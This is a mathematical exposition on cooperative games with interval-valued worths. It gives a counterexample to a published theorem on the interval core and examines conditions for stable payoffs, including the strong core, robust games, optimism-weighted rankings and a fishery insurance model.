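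1. The interval core is non-empty if and only if two equations hold. L(N) must equal the smallest total Σ a_i that gives every coalition at least L(S), and U(N) must equal the smallest total Σ b_i that gives every coalition at least U(S).
2. By the duality theorem of linear programming, these smallest totals equal the largest values of Σ λ_S L(S) and Σ λ_S U(S) over all balanced weights.
3. The equations therefore hold exactly when no balanced weights give more than L(N) in the lower game or more than U(N) in the upper game, which is I-balancedness.

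The second and third steps are correct. The first is wrong in one direction. The two equations guarantee some a in the core of L and some b in the core of U, but a and b come from separate minimisations, so a_i ≤ b_i need not hold.

A game with three players shows that the gap is real.

| Coalition | Interval w | L | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each single player | [0, 0] | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | [0, 2] | 0 | 2 |
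| 1 and 3 | [1, 1] | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | [1, 1] | 1 | 1 |
| All three | [1, 2] | 1 | 2 |

In the lower game, players 1 and 3 must together receive the whole worth of 1, so player 2 gets nothing. Players 2 and 3 must also together receive 1, so player 1 gets nothing, and the core is the single vector (0, 0, 1). In the upper game, players 1 and 2 must together receive the whole worth of 2, so player 3 gets nothing. Players 1 and 2 must then get at least 1 each, because each of them forms a pair with player 3 that has worth 1. The core is therefore the single vector (1, 1, 0).

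Both cores are non-empty, so the game is I-balanced. The balanced collections can also be checked directly. The tightest gives each pair weight ½ and yields ½([0, 2] + [1, 1] + [1, 1]) = [1, 2], which equals w(N). But any element of the interval core would need lower endpoints a = (0, 0, 1) and upper endpoints b = (1, 1, 0). Player 3's lower endpoint would then exceed the upper one, so the interval core is empty and the theorem is false as stated.

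Player 3 is indispensable when the worths are low and superfluous when they are high, so Player 3's stable payoff falls as the total rises. An interval payoff cannot represent this.

The failure can also occur when the cores are larger than single points. If both ends of w(N) rise by 0.2, to [1.2, 2.2], both cores grow, but player 3 gets at least 0.8 in the core of the lower game and at most 0.2 in the core of the upper game. The interval core stays empty until both ends have risen by 0.5, when it first contains ([0.5, 1], [0.5, 1], [0.5, 0.5]).

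The same game separates the interval core from the dominance core more sharply than Alparslan Gök's example, because here the grand coalition wastes nothing. Suppose each player is offered [⅓, ⅔]. Players 1 and 3 together receive [⅔, 4/3], while their own worth is [1, 1]. Neither interval is weakly better than the other, so the proposal is not in the interval core. But players 1 and 3 cannot dominate it, since any payoffs within their own worth would lower their best case from 4/3 to at most 1. Players 1 and 2 cannot either, because their worst case would fall from ⅔ to 0. The proposal is therefore in the dominance core. When a coalition's total under a proposal cannot be ranked against its own worth, the proposal fails the interval core condition, but that coalition cannot dominate it.

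Alparslan Gök's thesis contains the missing condition elsewhere, in the definition of a "square" operation that combines a vector a from the core of L with a vector b from the core of U only when a_i ≤ b_i for every player i. The thesis correctly states that both games must be balanced for the result to be non-empty, but does not claim that this is sufficient.

No formal correction of the theorem seems to have appeared. *Set-valued solution concepts using interval-type payoffs for interval games* (2011) still states "a necessary and sufficient condition" for a non-empty interval core, and if that condition is I-balancedness, the counterexample applies to it as well. The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists 24 works that cite the article, and none has a title that indicates a correction. Kimms and Drechsel come closest in *Cost sharing under uncertainty* (2009), where they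 warn that "pitfalls exist" in computing interval-core elements by treating the two ends of the intervals separately, as the first step of the theorem's proof does.

*Convex Interval Games* quotes the theorem, but its main results about the interval core do not depend on it, because their proofs construct members of the interval core directly.

### Conditions that do hold

One direction of the theorem still holds. If the interval core contains a vector with lower endpoints a and upper endpoints b, then a is in the core of L and b is in the core of U. Both games are therefore balanced, so the interval game is I-balanced. A game that is not I-balanced thus has an empty interval core, but I-balancedness does not guarantee that the interval core is non-empty.

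The theorem also holds for two players, although the thesis's construction can fail. To show that an interval imputation exists whenever w(N) is weakly better than the sum of the solo intervals, Alparslan Gök gives every player except the last their solo interval and gives the last player what remains of w(N) at each endpoint. If partner 2 is last, this gives ([1, 3], [9, 9]). If partner 1 is last, partner 2 gets [2, 5] and partner 1 gets "[8, 7]", which is not an interval.

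The result is correct, and its proof is easy to repair. We can first choose high ends that give each player i at least U(i) and add up to U(N), then choose each low end anywhere between L(i) and that player's high end. The low ends can add up to any total from Σ L(i) to U(N), which includes L(N). With two players there are no intermediate coalitions, so every interval imputation is in the interval core, and any counterexample needs at least three players.

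For larger games, two conditions are each sufficient.

**Strong balancedness.** If every selection has a non-empty core, so does the least favourable one, in which the grand coalition earns L(N) and every other coalition S earns U(S). Let a be a vector in its core, and let b be a plus any non-negative division of U(N) − L(N) among the players. Then a totals L(N), b totals U(N), and both give every smaller coalition S at least U(S). Since a_i ≤ b_i, each [a_i, b_i] is an interval. For the partners, a = (5, 5) with the extra 2 shared equally gives ([5, 6], [5, 6]).

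If the lower game L and the length game are both balanced, we can choose a from the core of L and c from the core of the length game, and set b = a + c. At the high end, each coalition S then receives at least L(S) + (U(S) − L(S)) = U(S), and the high ends add up to U(N). Each c_i is at least the width of player i's solo interval, which cannot be negative, so a_i ≤ b_i.

The conditions do not imply each other. The partners' game is strongly balanced, but its length game is not balanced, since the solo widths add up to 5 and the joint width is 2. In the glove game, the lower game and the length game are both balanced, each with core (0, 0, 10), but the glove game itself is not strongly balanced because one of its mixed selections has an empty core.

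Neither condition is necessary. Suppose two players have solo worths [0, 4] and [0, 0] and a joint worth of [3, 5]. The game fails both conditions, yet ([3, 4], [0, 1]) is in its interval core.

A condition that is both necessary and sufficient comes from applying duality to both ends at once. Recall the timetable in which each player has one day to divide among coalitions. Now there are two days, a bad one on which coalitions earn their lower worths and a good one on which they earn their upper worths. Players may move time from the good day to the bad day, but not the other way. *The interval core is non-empty exactly when no such timetable earns more than L(N) + U(N).* In symbols,

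Σ λ_S L(S) + Σ μ_S U(S) ≤ L(N) + U(N)

for all non-negative weights λ_S and μ_S such that, for every player, the λ-weights of the coalitions containing that player sum to at least 1, and the λ-weights and μ-weights together sum to 2.

The condition is necessary because a player with interval payoff [a_i, b_i] cannot gain by moving time from a day that gives b_i to one that gives a_i. It is sufficient by Farkas's lemma. I-balancedness covers only timetables in which nobody moves any time. In the three-player counterexample, players 1 and 2 spend the good day together, while player 3 gives up the good day and works two bad days, one with player 1 and one with player 2. The total worth is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, but L(N) + U(N) is only 3.

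### Computing an element

In practice one can skip the weights and look for an element directly. The unknowns are the 2n numbers a_1, …, a_n and b_1, …, b_n, and the conditions are

a(N) = L(N), b(N) = U(N), a(S) ≥ L(S) and b(S) ≥ U(S) for every other coalition S, and a_i ≤ b_i for every player i.

All of these conditions are linear, so a single linear program either finds an element of the interval core or proves that there is none. Alparslan Gök lists the same conditions without a_i ≤ b_i and observes that computing the interval core is no harder than computing an ordinary core. This is still true with a_i ≤ b_i included, because it adds only n inequalities to a list that roughly doubles with each new player.

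Leaving out the constraints that each payoff's low end be at most its high end can produce invalid payoffs even when the interval core is non-empty. For the partners, a program that handled the ends separately could return (8, 2) for the low ends and (3, 9) for the high ends. Each is in the core of the corresponding game, but partner 1's payoff would run from 8 to 3, which is not an interval.

The length of the list is a more serious obstacle. With 20 players there are over a million coalitions and over two million inequalities. In many applications the worths are also hard to compute. Kimms and Drechsel's example is lot sizing with uncertain demand, where a firm decides when to order and how much, weighing the fixed cost of each order against the cost of holding stock. Firms that order together can share the fixed costs, and they must then divide the total bill. The worths are now costs,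 so the inequalities for coalitions are reversed, but a_i ≤ b_i stays the same. Finding a coalition's cost at either end of its interval requires solving a planning problem.

Kimms and Drechsel developed a general mathematical programming algorithm that finds an element of the interval core. In her book *Cooperative Lot Sizing Games in Supply Chains*, Drechsel computes core elements by constraint generation, which avoids writing down every inequality. The method starts with a few coalitions and solves a small linear program containing only their inequalities. It then searches for a coalition that would do better on its own than under the proposed payoffs, adds that coalition's inequality and solves again. If no such coalition exists, the proposal is in the core. If the small program has no solution, neither does the full one, so the core is empty.

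The three-player counterexample shows how this works when both ends are in the same program. With only the two totals and a_i ≤ b_i as constraints, the program might return [⅓, ⅔] for everyone. At the low end, players 1 and 3 together receive ⅔ but could earn 1, and the same is true of players 2 and 3. Adding the inequalities for these two pairs forces player 3's low end, and therefore also the high end, to be at least 1. That leaves at most 1 of the upper total of 2 for players 1 and 2, who could earn 2 together. Adding their inequality would require the high ends to sum to at least 3, so the program has no solution. These three coalition inequalities are enough to prove that the interval core is empty, and they belong to the same three coalitions that earned 4 in the two-day timetable.

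## Payoffs that are stable in every selection

An interval-core agreement such as ([1, 3], [9, 9]) can leave a player worse off than if they had worked alone. Players who want to rule this out can insist on payoffs that no coalition would reject, whatever the true worths are.

Bok and Hladík call a payoff vector a strong imputation if it is an imputation of every selection. The strong core is the set of payoff vectors that lie in the core of every selection, while the selection core is the union of those cores. The term "strong" comes from strong solutions in interval linear algebra.

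A non-empty strong core is a much stronger property than strong balancedness, which allows different selections to have different stable payoffs.

### When a fixed payoff can be safe

*The strong core is non-empty exactly when w(N) is a single number and the upper game has a non-empty core.*

Suppose x is in the strong core, meaning that it is in the core of every selection. The lower and upper games are both selections, so x is in the core of each. The payoffs in x must sum to both L(N) and U(N), so L(N) = U(N).

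Conversely, suppose w(N) is a single number and x is in the core of the upper game. Then the grand coalition has the same worth in every selection v, and x distributes exactly that amount. Every smaller coalition S receives x(S) ≥ U(S) ≥ v(S), so x is in the core of v.

The proof also shows that when w(N) is a single number, the strong core is the core of the upper game. By the same argument, a strong imputation exists exactly when w(N) is a single number and the players' highest solo worths sum to at most that number.

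The strong core of the two partners' game is empty because their joint business may earn anything from 10 to 12, and no fixed payoff can add up to every total in that range. Even (4, 6), which would never give either partner a reason to leave, is excluded because it adds up to only 10. An uncertain total rules out every fixed payoff, whether or not any coalition would leave.

The strong core is more useful in bankruptcies, where the creditors usually know the size of the estate. If two creditors have claims in [60, 70] and [80, 90] on an estate of 100, the strong core consists of the divisions from (20, 80) to (60, 40). Whenever the lowest possible claims add up to at least the estate, the strong core consists of all divisions of the estate that give each creditor between zero and their lowest possible claim.

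When w(N) is a single number, the strong core also equals the interval core, because every interval payoff is then a single number too. A number is weakly better than w(S) only if it is at least U(S). Alparslan Gök remarks that the interval core is non-empty in this case exactly when the upper game is balanced. The theorem about I-balanced games therefore holds here, though it is false in general.

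### Payoffs that depend on the total

The obvious repair is to let the payoffs depend on what the grand coalition earns. For each total R in w(N), we look for a payoff vector x with

x(N) = R, and x(S) ≥ U(S) for every coalition S other than N.

Such a vector is in the core of every selection in which the grand coalition earns R. These vectors exist for every R in w(N) exactly when the game is strongly balanced. For R = L(N), they are the core payoffs of the least favourable selection, and that core is non-empty exactly when the game is strongly balanced. For any larger R, the players can start from one of these payoffs and divide the extra R − L(N) in any way that gives no player a negative share.

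In a strongly balanced game, then, the stable payoff need only depend on the total, not on the other worths. This matters in practice because people who work together see their total earnings but never learn what smaller groups would have earned.

Grabisch and Lorenzini describe a similar idea from Ieong and Shoham, who let players sign contracts that list a division for every state of the world. For risk-neutral players, a contract is in their "ex-post core" if, in every state, each coalition receives at least its worth in that state. If the states are the selections of an interval game, such a contract exists exactly when the game is strongly balanced. A contract that depends only on the total is thus available in the same games, and it is much easier to enforce.

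If the game is not strongly balanced, payoffs of this kind exist only for totals of at least M, the smallest total that can give every smaller coalition at least its highest worth. In the glove game M is 20, so such payoffs exist only if the pair of gloves sells for the highest possible price. In the three-player example from Bok and Hladík's slides, M is 16 and the group earns at most 7, so no such payoffs exist.

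In a two-player game, the payoffs that are safe for some possible total form the mini-core set. In the partners' game, these are the vectors with x₁ ≥ 3, x₂ ≥ 5 and x₁ + x₂ between 10 and 12.

| Total R | Partner 1's payoff, stable in some selection | Partner 1's payoff, stable in every selection with total R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 8 | 3 to 5 |
| 11 | 1 to 9 | 3 to 6 |
| 12 | 1 to 10 | 3 to 7 |

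The region has corners (3, 7), (5, 5), (7, 5) and (3, 9) and area 6, compared with 16 for the selection core. At each total, partner 1's range is 5 shorter than in the selection core. This difference is the sum of the widths of the two solo intervals, 2 and 3, so each extra unit of uncertainty about a solo worth reduces the partners' room for bargaining by one unit.

The partners must still choose one division for each total. Alparslan Gök describes a rule that starts each partner at some point of their solo interval and splits the remainder of the total equally. Starting from the highest solo worths gives (4, 6) when the total is 10 and (5, 7) when it is 12. In a strongly balanced game, this division is always in the mini-core set because the remainder is never negative. Starting from the lowest solo worths can give a division outside that set. If the solo worths are [0, 0] and [0, 10] and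 the joint worth is 10, each partner gets 5, although partner 2 might earn 10 alone.

### Robust cooperative games

Researchers in control engineering and operations research have studied much the same requirement under the name of robust cooperative games. Raja and Grammatico (2020), in *Payoff distribution in robust coalitional games on time-varying networks*, consider a family of games in which the worths of all coalitions except the grand coalition vary within bounds. They fix the grand coalition's worth because, they argue, it becomes certain once the coalition has formed, while the other worths remain uncertain. They define the robust core as the intersection of the cores of all the games in the family. Their example is a group of households that generate renewable energy and operate their batteries together to save money. How much a smaller group would save depends on how much energy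 its members generate.

If the family contains every selection of an interval game with a known w(N), the robust core is by definition the strong core. Raja and Grammatico also note that the robust core equals the core of the upper game if the family contains the upper game. That condition is unnecessary if we define the upper game by each coalition's highest worth in the family, because a payoff is stable throughout the family exactly when each coalition gets at least its highest worth, even if those highest worths cannot occur together. So when the total is fixed, replacing a family of games with the intervals that span each coalition's worths leaves the robust core unchanged.

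*Dynamic Coalitional TU Games* (Bauso and Nedić, 2011) describes a bargaining process that also leads to the core of the upper game. In each round, every player averages the proposals of the players they can observe, then moves to the nearest division that satisfies every coalition they belong to, given that round's worths. Bauso and Nedić prove that if the core of the upper game is non-empty, then under some conditions on who observes whom, all the proposals converge with probability 1 to a single division in that core.

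A different definition allows the total to vary. Doan and Nguyen (2014), in *Robust Newsvendor Games with Ambiguity in Demand Distributions*, study retailers who order stock together without knowing the joint distribution of their demands. The retailers agree on fixed shares z_i of whatever they earn, with the shares adding up to 1. A coalition S has no reason to leave if its combined share is at least v(S)/v(N) in every possible game v. Doan and Nguyen prove that shares that keep every coalition from leaving exist exactly when the highest values of these ratios satisfy a balancedness condition like the ordinary one.

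The strong core contains sums of money, so these shares are not elements of it. On a box of intervals, suppose L(N) is positive and no coalition's highest worth is negative. The highest ratio for S is then U(S)/L(N), so the shares are stable exactly when splitting L(N) in these shares gives every smaller coalition S at least U(S). Stable shares therefore exist exactly when the game is strongly balanced. In the partners' game, partner 1's share can be anywhere from 30% to 50%. If the total is 12, partner 1 gets between 3.6 and 6, a narrower range than the 3 to 7 in the table.

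When the total is uncertain, the shape of the set of possible worths matters. Suppose two partners can earn 3 and 4 alone and 10 together in a bad year, and twice as much in a good year. Shares of 40% and 60% are stable in both years. But the corresponding interval game, with worths [3, 6], [4, 8] and [10, 20], is not strongly balanced, because it also allows a year in which the partners could earn 6 and 8 alone, a total of 14, but only 10 together.

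### Weaker guarantees

Much of this literature looks for weaker guarantees when no payoff is stable in every selection. Suppose three players earn nothing alone, exactly 10 together, and between 0 and 8 in any pair. The strong core is empty because giving every pair at least 8 would require a total of 12. But if each pair earns 6 on average, an equal division gives every pair 6⅔, which is more than it could expect to earn by leaving.

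When a game is repeated, it can be enough for payoffs to be stable on average. Bauso and Timmer (2009), in *Robust dynamic cooperative games*, assume that the worths in each period lie in a polyhedron, a region bounded by linear inequalities, and that the players know the long-run averages. They design payment rules that keep each coalition's excess bounded over time and guarantee each player a certain average payoff. Bauso and Reddy (2010), in *Robust allocation rules in dynamical cooperative TU games*, construct rules that converge to the core of the average game even if the person setting the payments has only a vague measure of the extra reward each coalition has received so far. Bauso and Nedić also use the average game when the upper game has an empty core. In all these cases a pair of players may do better by leaving in a particular period, so the players need a reason to think about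 the long run.

If the game is played once but the players have data, they can try to estimate the averages. *Distributionally robust stability of payoff allocations in stochastic coalitional games* (Pantazis, Franci and colleagues, 2023) allows for errors in these estimates, again with a known total. Each coalition considers all the probability distributions within some distance ε of its sample, where distance is how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. A payoff is in the distributionally robust core if it gives each coalition at least its highest expected worth over these distributions.

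In the three-player example, suppose every pair's sampled worths average 6. The highest expected worth within distance ε is then 6 + ε, and a stable division exists as long as ε is at most ⅔. When ε reaches 2, each pair must again receive at least 8, as in the strong core. Pantazis and colleagues show how to choose ε so that, with a given confidence, every payoff in their core is also stable under the true expected worths. As the samples grow and ε shrinks suitably, their core converges to the core defined by those expected worths.

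*Probably approximately correct stability of allocations in uncertain coalitional games* (2023) keeps the worst-case idea without assuming that anyone knows the bounds. Its "scenario core" consists of the allocations that give each coalition at least the highest worth observed for it in a sample. If no pair has earned more than 6.5, the equal division passes, although a pair could earn 8 next time. The scenario core contains the strong core because observed worths cannot exceed the true upper bounds.

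### The price of the guarantee

Sakr, Araldo and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory*, argue that worst-case stability is too strict for investors because risk-free investments are rare. They study a network operator and several service providers who jointly pay for computing equipment at the edge of a telephone network. They keep Doan and Nguyen's fixed shares, but consider only the probability that revenues will fall in a range where some shares are stable. In their simulations, the lower bound on this probability reaches 1 when the providers are of similar size. When revenues vary widely, the bound can be close to zero even though the investment is very likely to be profitable for everyone. A low bound does not prove that the coalition is unstable, but investors may learn little from a stability requirement in such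 a case.

The worst case may also be impossible. In the glove game, giving player 3 the whole price is stable at every possible price. Under the cautious position, it is still unstable at a price of 10, because players 1 and 3 could earn twice as much as the whole group in the mixed selection.

The guarantee is very useful when the worst case can actually happen, especially if the players can leave after the total is known. Neither partner can prove what partner 1 would have earned alone this year. If partner 1 receives at least 3, partner 1 has no claim to make, so the partners never need to settle the question.

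They do need to agree on the upper bounds, and each has a reason to exaggerate. If partner 2 persuades partner 1 that partner 2 could earn up to 7 alone instead of 5, partner 2's guaranteed minimum rises from 5 to 7, and (3, 7) becomes the only safe division of a total of 10. This exaggeration would not change the selection core.

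## Reducing each interval to a number or a rank

Suppose partner 2 offers partner 1 a fixed wage of 2 and keeps whatever else the joint business earns. The weakly better order cannot rank a sure 2 against the [1, 3] that partner 1 could earn alone, but partner 1 still has to accept or reject the offer.

One can therefore assume that every player has an attitude to uncertainty, or a rule for ranking any two intervals, and use it to compare intervals that the weakly better order does not rank. This is the fourth position on what makes a division stable.

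### Optimism weights for two players

The rule that starts each of two players at a point of their solo interval and splits the rest of the total equally needs a way to choose those points. Alparslan-Gok and colleagues gave each player a weight α_i between 0 and 1 that measures optimism. A player with weight α_i counts the solo interval as the single number

s_i = α_i U(i) + (1 − α_i) L(i).

A weight of 0 picks the lowest solo worth, 1 picks the highest and ½ picks the midpoint. The division of a total t is then

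ψ^α(t) = (s₁ + β, s₂ + β), where β = ½(t − s₁ − s₂).

The players attach numbers only to their solo worths. They don't need to guess the total t, because the rule gives a division for each possible total. If both partners are pessimists (α = (0, 0)), they start from their lowest solo worths, 1 and 2, so a total of 10 leaves 7 to split and the division is (4.5, 5.5). Two optimists start from their highest solo worths and get (4, 6), as before.

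Alparslan Gök proves that, for a given α, this is the only rule with three properties:

- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to t.
- α-symmetry: if s₁ = s₂, the players get equal payoffs.
- Translation covariance: if player i's solo interval rises by a fixed amount a_i for each i, and the joint interval rises by a₁ + a₂, then player i's payoff rises by a_i.

ψ^α has all three properties, and no other rule does. In any game, subtracting s₁ and s₂ from the two solo intervals and s₁ + s₂ from the joint interval gives a new game in which both solo intervals reduce to 0. A rule with the three properties gives the players equal payoffs in this new game, by α-symmetry, so by efficiency each gets β, half of the new total. By covariance, player i gets s_i more in the original game, so the rule gives s_i + β, as ψ^α does.

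Most of the restriction comes from α-symmetry. With α = (0, 0), it requires equal payoffs for a player who is sure of 2 and a player who could earn anything from 2 to 50. The properties don't determine α, since each α has its own rule that satisfies them.

As α_i rises from 0 to 1, player i's payoff rises by half the width of the solo interval. If partner 1 is an optimist and partner 2 a pessimist, a total of 10 is split (5.5, 4.5), and partner 2 gets less than the 5 they might have earned alone. Each partner thus has a reason to claim to be more optimistic than they are. Partner 1 can at least compare a claim about what partner 2 could earn alone with the records of similar businesses, but nobody can check how optimistic a partner really is.

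### A bankruptcy with an uncertain estate

Alparslan Gök applies the rule to two creditors with known claims of 70 and 90 on an estate worth between 100 and 120. The worths follow from the same formula as in the founding paper, though there the claims were uncertain rather than the estate. Creditor 1 can count on between 100 − 90 = 10 and 120 − 90 = 30, creditor 2 on between 30 and 50, and the two together on [100, 120]. With α = (0, 0), the creditors start from 10 and 30:

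| Estate | Equal extra β | Creditor 1 | Creditor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| 106 | 33 | 43 | 63 |
| 110 | 35 | 45 | 65 |
| 114 | 37 | 47 | 67 |
| 120 | 40 | 50 | 70 |

Creditor 1 always gets at least 30 and creditor 2 at least 50, so neither has a claim to more, whatever the solo worths turn out to be.

Any other pair of equal weights gives the same table. The two solo intervals have the same width, so raising both weights equally adds the same amount to both starting points and leaves less to split. Creditor 1 gets t/2 − 10 + 10(α₁ − α₂), so only the difference between the weights matters. With α = (1, 0), the creditors split every estate equally, although one claim is larger by 20. These weights are hard to defend because they count the same estate as 120 in creditor 1's worth and as 100 in creditor 2's.

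### Ranking every pair of intervals

With more than two players, coalitions must compare their total payoffs with their worths, so weights for single players are not enough. One can value every interval [a, b] at a + α(b − a), using the same α for all players. Leonid Hurwicz proposed this criterion in 1951 for decisions without probabilities. It can compare any two intervals, though some tie.

In *A new approach of cooperative interval games* (2012), Han, Sun and Xu ranked intervals by their midpoints, which corresponds to α = ½. Van den Brink and colleagues object that this ignores the uncertainty and in effect assumes that players are risk neutral. They suggest that risk-averse players would compare only the low ends (α = 0), and risk-loving players perhaps only the high ends (α = 1).

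Any such ranking defines a core, which is the interval core with the ranking in place of the weakly better order. (Han, Sun and Xu ask only that the payoffs add up to an interval with the same midpoint as w(N).) An interval that is weakly better than another has at least as high a value for every α, so this core always contains the interval core. Conversely, an agreement that passes the test at both α = 0 and α = 1 gives every coalition a low end and a high end at least as high as its own. *The interval core therefore consists of exactly those agreements that are stable at every common degree of optimism.*

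The partners' game shows how much a ranking adds. If partner 1 gets a fixed wage c, partner 2 gets the rest, which is [10 − c, 12 − c].

| How the partners compare intervals | Stable wages for partner 1 |
|---|---|
| By low ends (α = 0) | 1 to 8 |
| By midpoints (α = ½) | 2 to 7.5 |
| By high ends (α = 1) | 3 to 7 |
| Weakly better order (interval core) | 3 to 7 |

Comparing midpoints allows the wage of 2, since 2 is the midpoint of [1, 3]. The interval core excludes it because partner 1 might have earned 3 alone. The midpoint ranking also allows a wage of 7.5, which leaves partner 2 with [2.5, 4.5] instead of [2, 5].

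A ranking can make agreement possible even where the interval core is empty. *Uncertainty in cooperative interval games* (Mallozzi and Vidal-Puga, 2019) gives the example of two players who can each earn [1, 3] alone and [2, 4] together. The interval core is empty because the upper ends of their solo intervals add up to 6, more than the 4 they can earn together at best. Two pessimists, who look only at the worst case, would still be content with 1 each.

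Looking only at midpoints ignores risk. In the glove game, the interval core gives player 3 the whole price of [10, 20], but the midpoint core also contains ([−5, 5], [0, 0], [15, 15]), in which player 1 guarantees player 3 a payoff of 15. Player 1 must then pay 5 if the price is low and gains 5 if it is high, which is a bad deal if player 1 dislikes risk at all.

Some authors therefore include the width in the ranking. Li, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Programming Models-Based Method for Deriving Profits Allocation Scheme with Interval-Valued Cooperative Games*, rank one interval above another if its midpoint is at least as high and its width no greater. They call this order total, but it cannot rank two intervals when one has both the higher midpoint and the greater width, as with [10, 20] and [0, 0]. A core that used this order would be empty in the glove game, because every player could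 refuse any uncertain payoff in favour of a certain zero, and at least one player must bear the uncertainty about the price.

### Converting before or after the division

Players may also differ in their optimism. Mallozzi and Vidal-Puga give each player a separate coefficient α_i and show that a coalition should then value its worth with the coefficient of its most optimistic member, because the members can trade. Suppose partner 1 looks only at low ends and partner 2 only at high ends. If each takes [5, 6] from the joint business, they value their payoffs at 5 and 6, or 11 in all. If partner 1 takes a sure 5 and partner 2 takes [5, 7], they value their payoffs at 5 and 7, or 12 in all. The most optimistic member should therefore bear all the uncertainty, and the joint business is worth 12 to these partners. The solo worths become 1 and 5, and the players can use the ordinary core. However,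 the 12 is a valuation, and the business may still earn only 10.

Mallozzi and Vidal-Puga then ask whether the order of the steps matters. The players could convert the worths to numbers and then apply a division rule, or apply the rule to the intervals and then convert each player's interval payoff. When the coefficients differ, no rule that always shares out exactly w(N) gives the same result both ways in every game. For example, the equal split above falls 1 short of the 12.

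With a common coefficient, the two routes agree for every game only if each player gets a fixed share of w(N), plus or minus a constant. Agreement at α = 0 means that the low ends of the payoffs depend only on the lower game, and agreement at α = 1 means that the high ends depend only on the upper game. If two ordinary games have the same v(N), and every coalition is worth at least as much in the second as in the first, then they are the lower and upper games of some interval game. No player's payoff can be smaller in the second game than in the first, because that player's interval would then have its ends in the wrong order. The payoffs have the same total in both games, so they must be identical. What smaller coalitions can earn therefore has no effect on the division.

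If the rule also treats interchangeable players alike, everyone gets an equal share. The partners would get [5, 6] each even if partner 2 could earn 9 alone. A stable division has to take such outside options into account, so anyone who wants stability must decide when to convert the intervals. The restriction is weaker if the rule only has to cover games in which larger coalitions never have narrower intervals. On those games, an interval version of the Shapley value also passes the test.

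### Fishery insurance with unequal power

*An interval-valued cooperative game method with power asymmetry for benefit allocation* (Hong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines a ranking with voting power. It models Chinese marine fishery insurance as a game between the government, a mutual insurance institution and the fishermen. In its example, which uses invented numbers, no player earns anything alone, and the three together earn [40, 44].

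Their ranking gives a degree of satisfaction between 0 and 1. When a coalition's payoff interval lies inside its worth interval, satisfaction is the room below the payoff divided by the total room below and above it. A sure payoff of 28 inside [22, 30] has 6 below and 2 above, so satisfaction is 0.75. Identical intervals get 0.5. For a payoff inside the worth interval, satisfaction is at least 0.5 exactly when the payoff's midpoint is at least as high as the worth's.

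Hong and colleagues derive power from a vote in which the government has 3 votes, the institution 2 and the fishermen 1, and 4 votes are needed to win. For each player, they count the winning coalitions that would lose without that player. The count is three for the government and one for each of the others, which gives power indices of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A coalition's power is the average of its members' indices.

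The model multiplies each pair's satisfaction by its power and finds the payoffs that maximize the smallest product. For a fixed target for that product, the conditions are linear, so a linear program can test whether the target is reachable. Hong and colleagues halve the range of possible targets 16 times and arrive at 0.2. The solution gives the government exactly 12, the institution exactly 16 and the fishermen the interval [12, 16].

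| Pair | Worth | Payoff | Satisfaction | Power | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and institution | [22, 30] | [28, 28] | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Government and fishermen | [24, 28] | [24, 28] | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Institution and fishermen | [20, 32] | [28, 32] | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Hong and colleagues call this an element of the interval-valued core, but the usual interval core is empty here. The upper ends of the pairs' intervals add up to 90, so the three players together would need at least 45, and they never earn more than 44. The agreement exists only because the ranking lets the government and the institution accept a sure 28 when they might have earned 30, which is a reasonable trade.

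The power weights are harder to justify, because they favour the weak. To reach a product of 0.2, a pair with power 0.4 needs a satisfaction of only 0.5, while the institution and the fishermen, with power 0.2, need a satisfaction of 1. The high ends of their payoffs must then add up to 32, so in every optimal solution the government, the player with the most power, gets at most 12 of the 44. Comparing midpoints without power weights would allow the government a payoff with a midpoint as high as 16.

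The model also requires every pair's payoff to lie inside its worth interval, so no pair may receive more than its highest worth. If full cooperation could bring in 50 instead of 44, the conditions would have no solution, although extra money should make agreement easier. Counting any payoff above the interval as fully satisfactory would remove this problem.

For comparison, Hong and colleagues compute an interval Shapley value with Moore's subtraction and then scale each player's share by the player's power. The government gets [18.83, 31.56], the institution [6.68, 10.12] and the fishermen [6.49, 10.32]. This division is unstable because the institution and the fishermen together receive about [13, 20] but could earn [20, 32] without the government. The payoffs also add up to [32, 52] instead of [40, 44], because Moore's subtraction widens the intervals. The scaling doesn't cause this,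 since the Shapley payoffs already add up to [32, 52] before it. The benchmark is weak, so beating it is little evidence for the model.

### Whether a ranking adds too much

The general objection to these methods is that they add information the intervals do not contain. The interval [1, 3] does not determine whether partner 1 should value it at 1.5 or 2.5, so two analysts with the same data can reach different conclusions by choosing different weights. In the partners' game, whether a wage of 2 is stable depends on a number that is not in the description of the business.

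Partner 1 still has to accept or refuse the offer. If partner 1 would accept any wage above 2.4 and refuse any below it, partner 1 is acting as if α were 0.7, even if no one has explicitly chosen a value for α. Leaving intervals unranked does not avoid the decision either. The interval core excludes any agreement that leaves a coalition with an unranked comparison, while the dominance core can keep it. Both are rules for deciding unranked cases, and they are cruder than a weight.

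This reply is convincing, but only for weights that the players themselves hold. It does not justify giving everyone the weight ½ just because midpoints are convenient, or assuming that a player who values [1, 3] at 2.4 would value [0, 100] at 70. When the weights are uncertain, knowing a range for them may be enough. If neither partner's weight exceeds ½, every wage from 2 to 7.5 is stable, and the partners don't need to know anything more about each other's optimism.

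## When the interval core and the selection core allow the same payoffs

The first open problem listed at the end of Alparslan Gök's thesis is to determine when the interval core and the selection core allow the same payoffs. She expected it to be difficult. Bok and Hladík called it the core coincidence problem and solved part of it in 2014. Bok published more theorems on it in 2018, but one of them is false. Correcting this theorem and combining it with some older results about ordinary games gives a full answer.

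Bok and Hladík compare interval payoffs with numerical payoffs using a map called gen, which turns a vector of intervals into the set of all vectors that take one number from each interval. For the two partners, gen turns the agreement ([5, 6], [5, 6]) into the square of all payoffs (x₁, x₂) with both numbers between 5 and 6. The payoffs generated by the interval core are the union of all such boxes over the agreements in the core. The problem is to find the games in which this union equals the selection core.

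Players choosing between the two approaches have reason to check whether the sets are equal. Unless they are, an interval agreement excludes from the start some payoffs that could prove stable.

### Lowering and raising a payoff

Write a ≤ x if a_i ≤ x_i for every player i.

*The interval core generates a payoff vector x exactly when the core of the lower game contains some a ≤ x and the core of the upper game contains some b ≥ x.*

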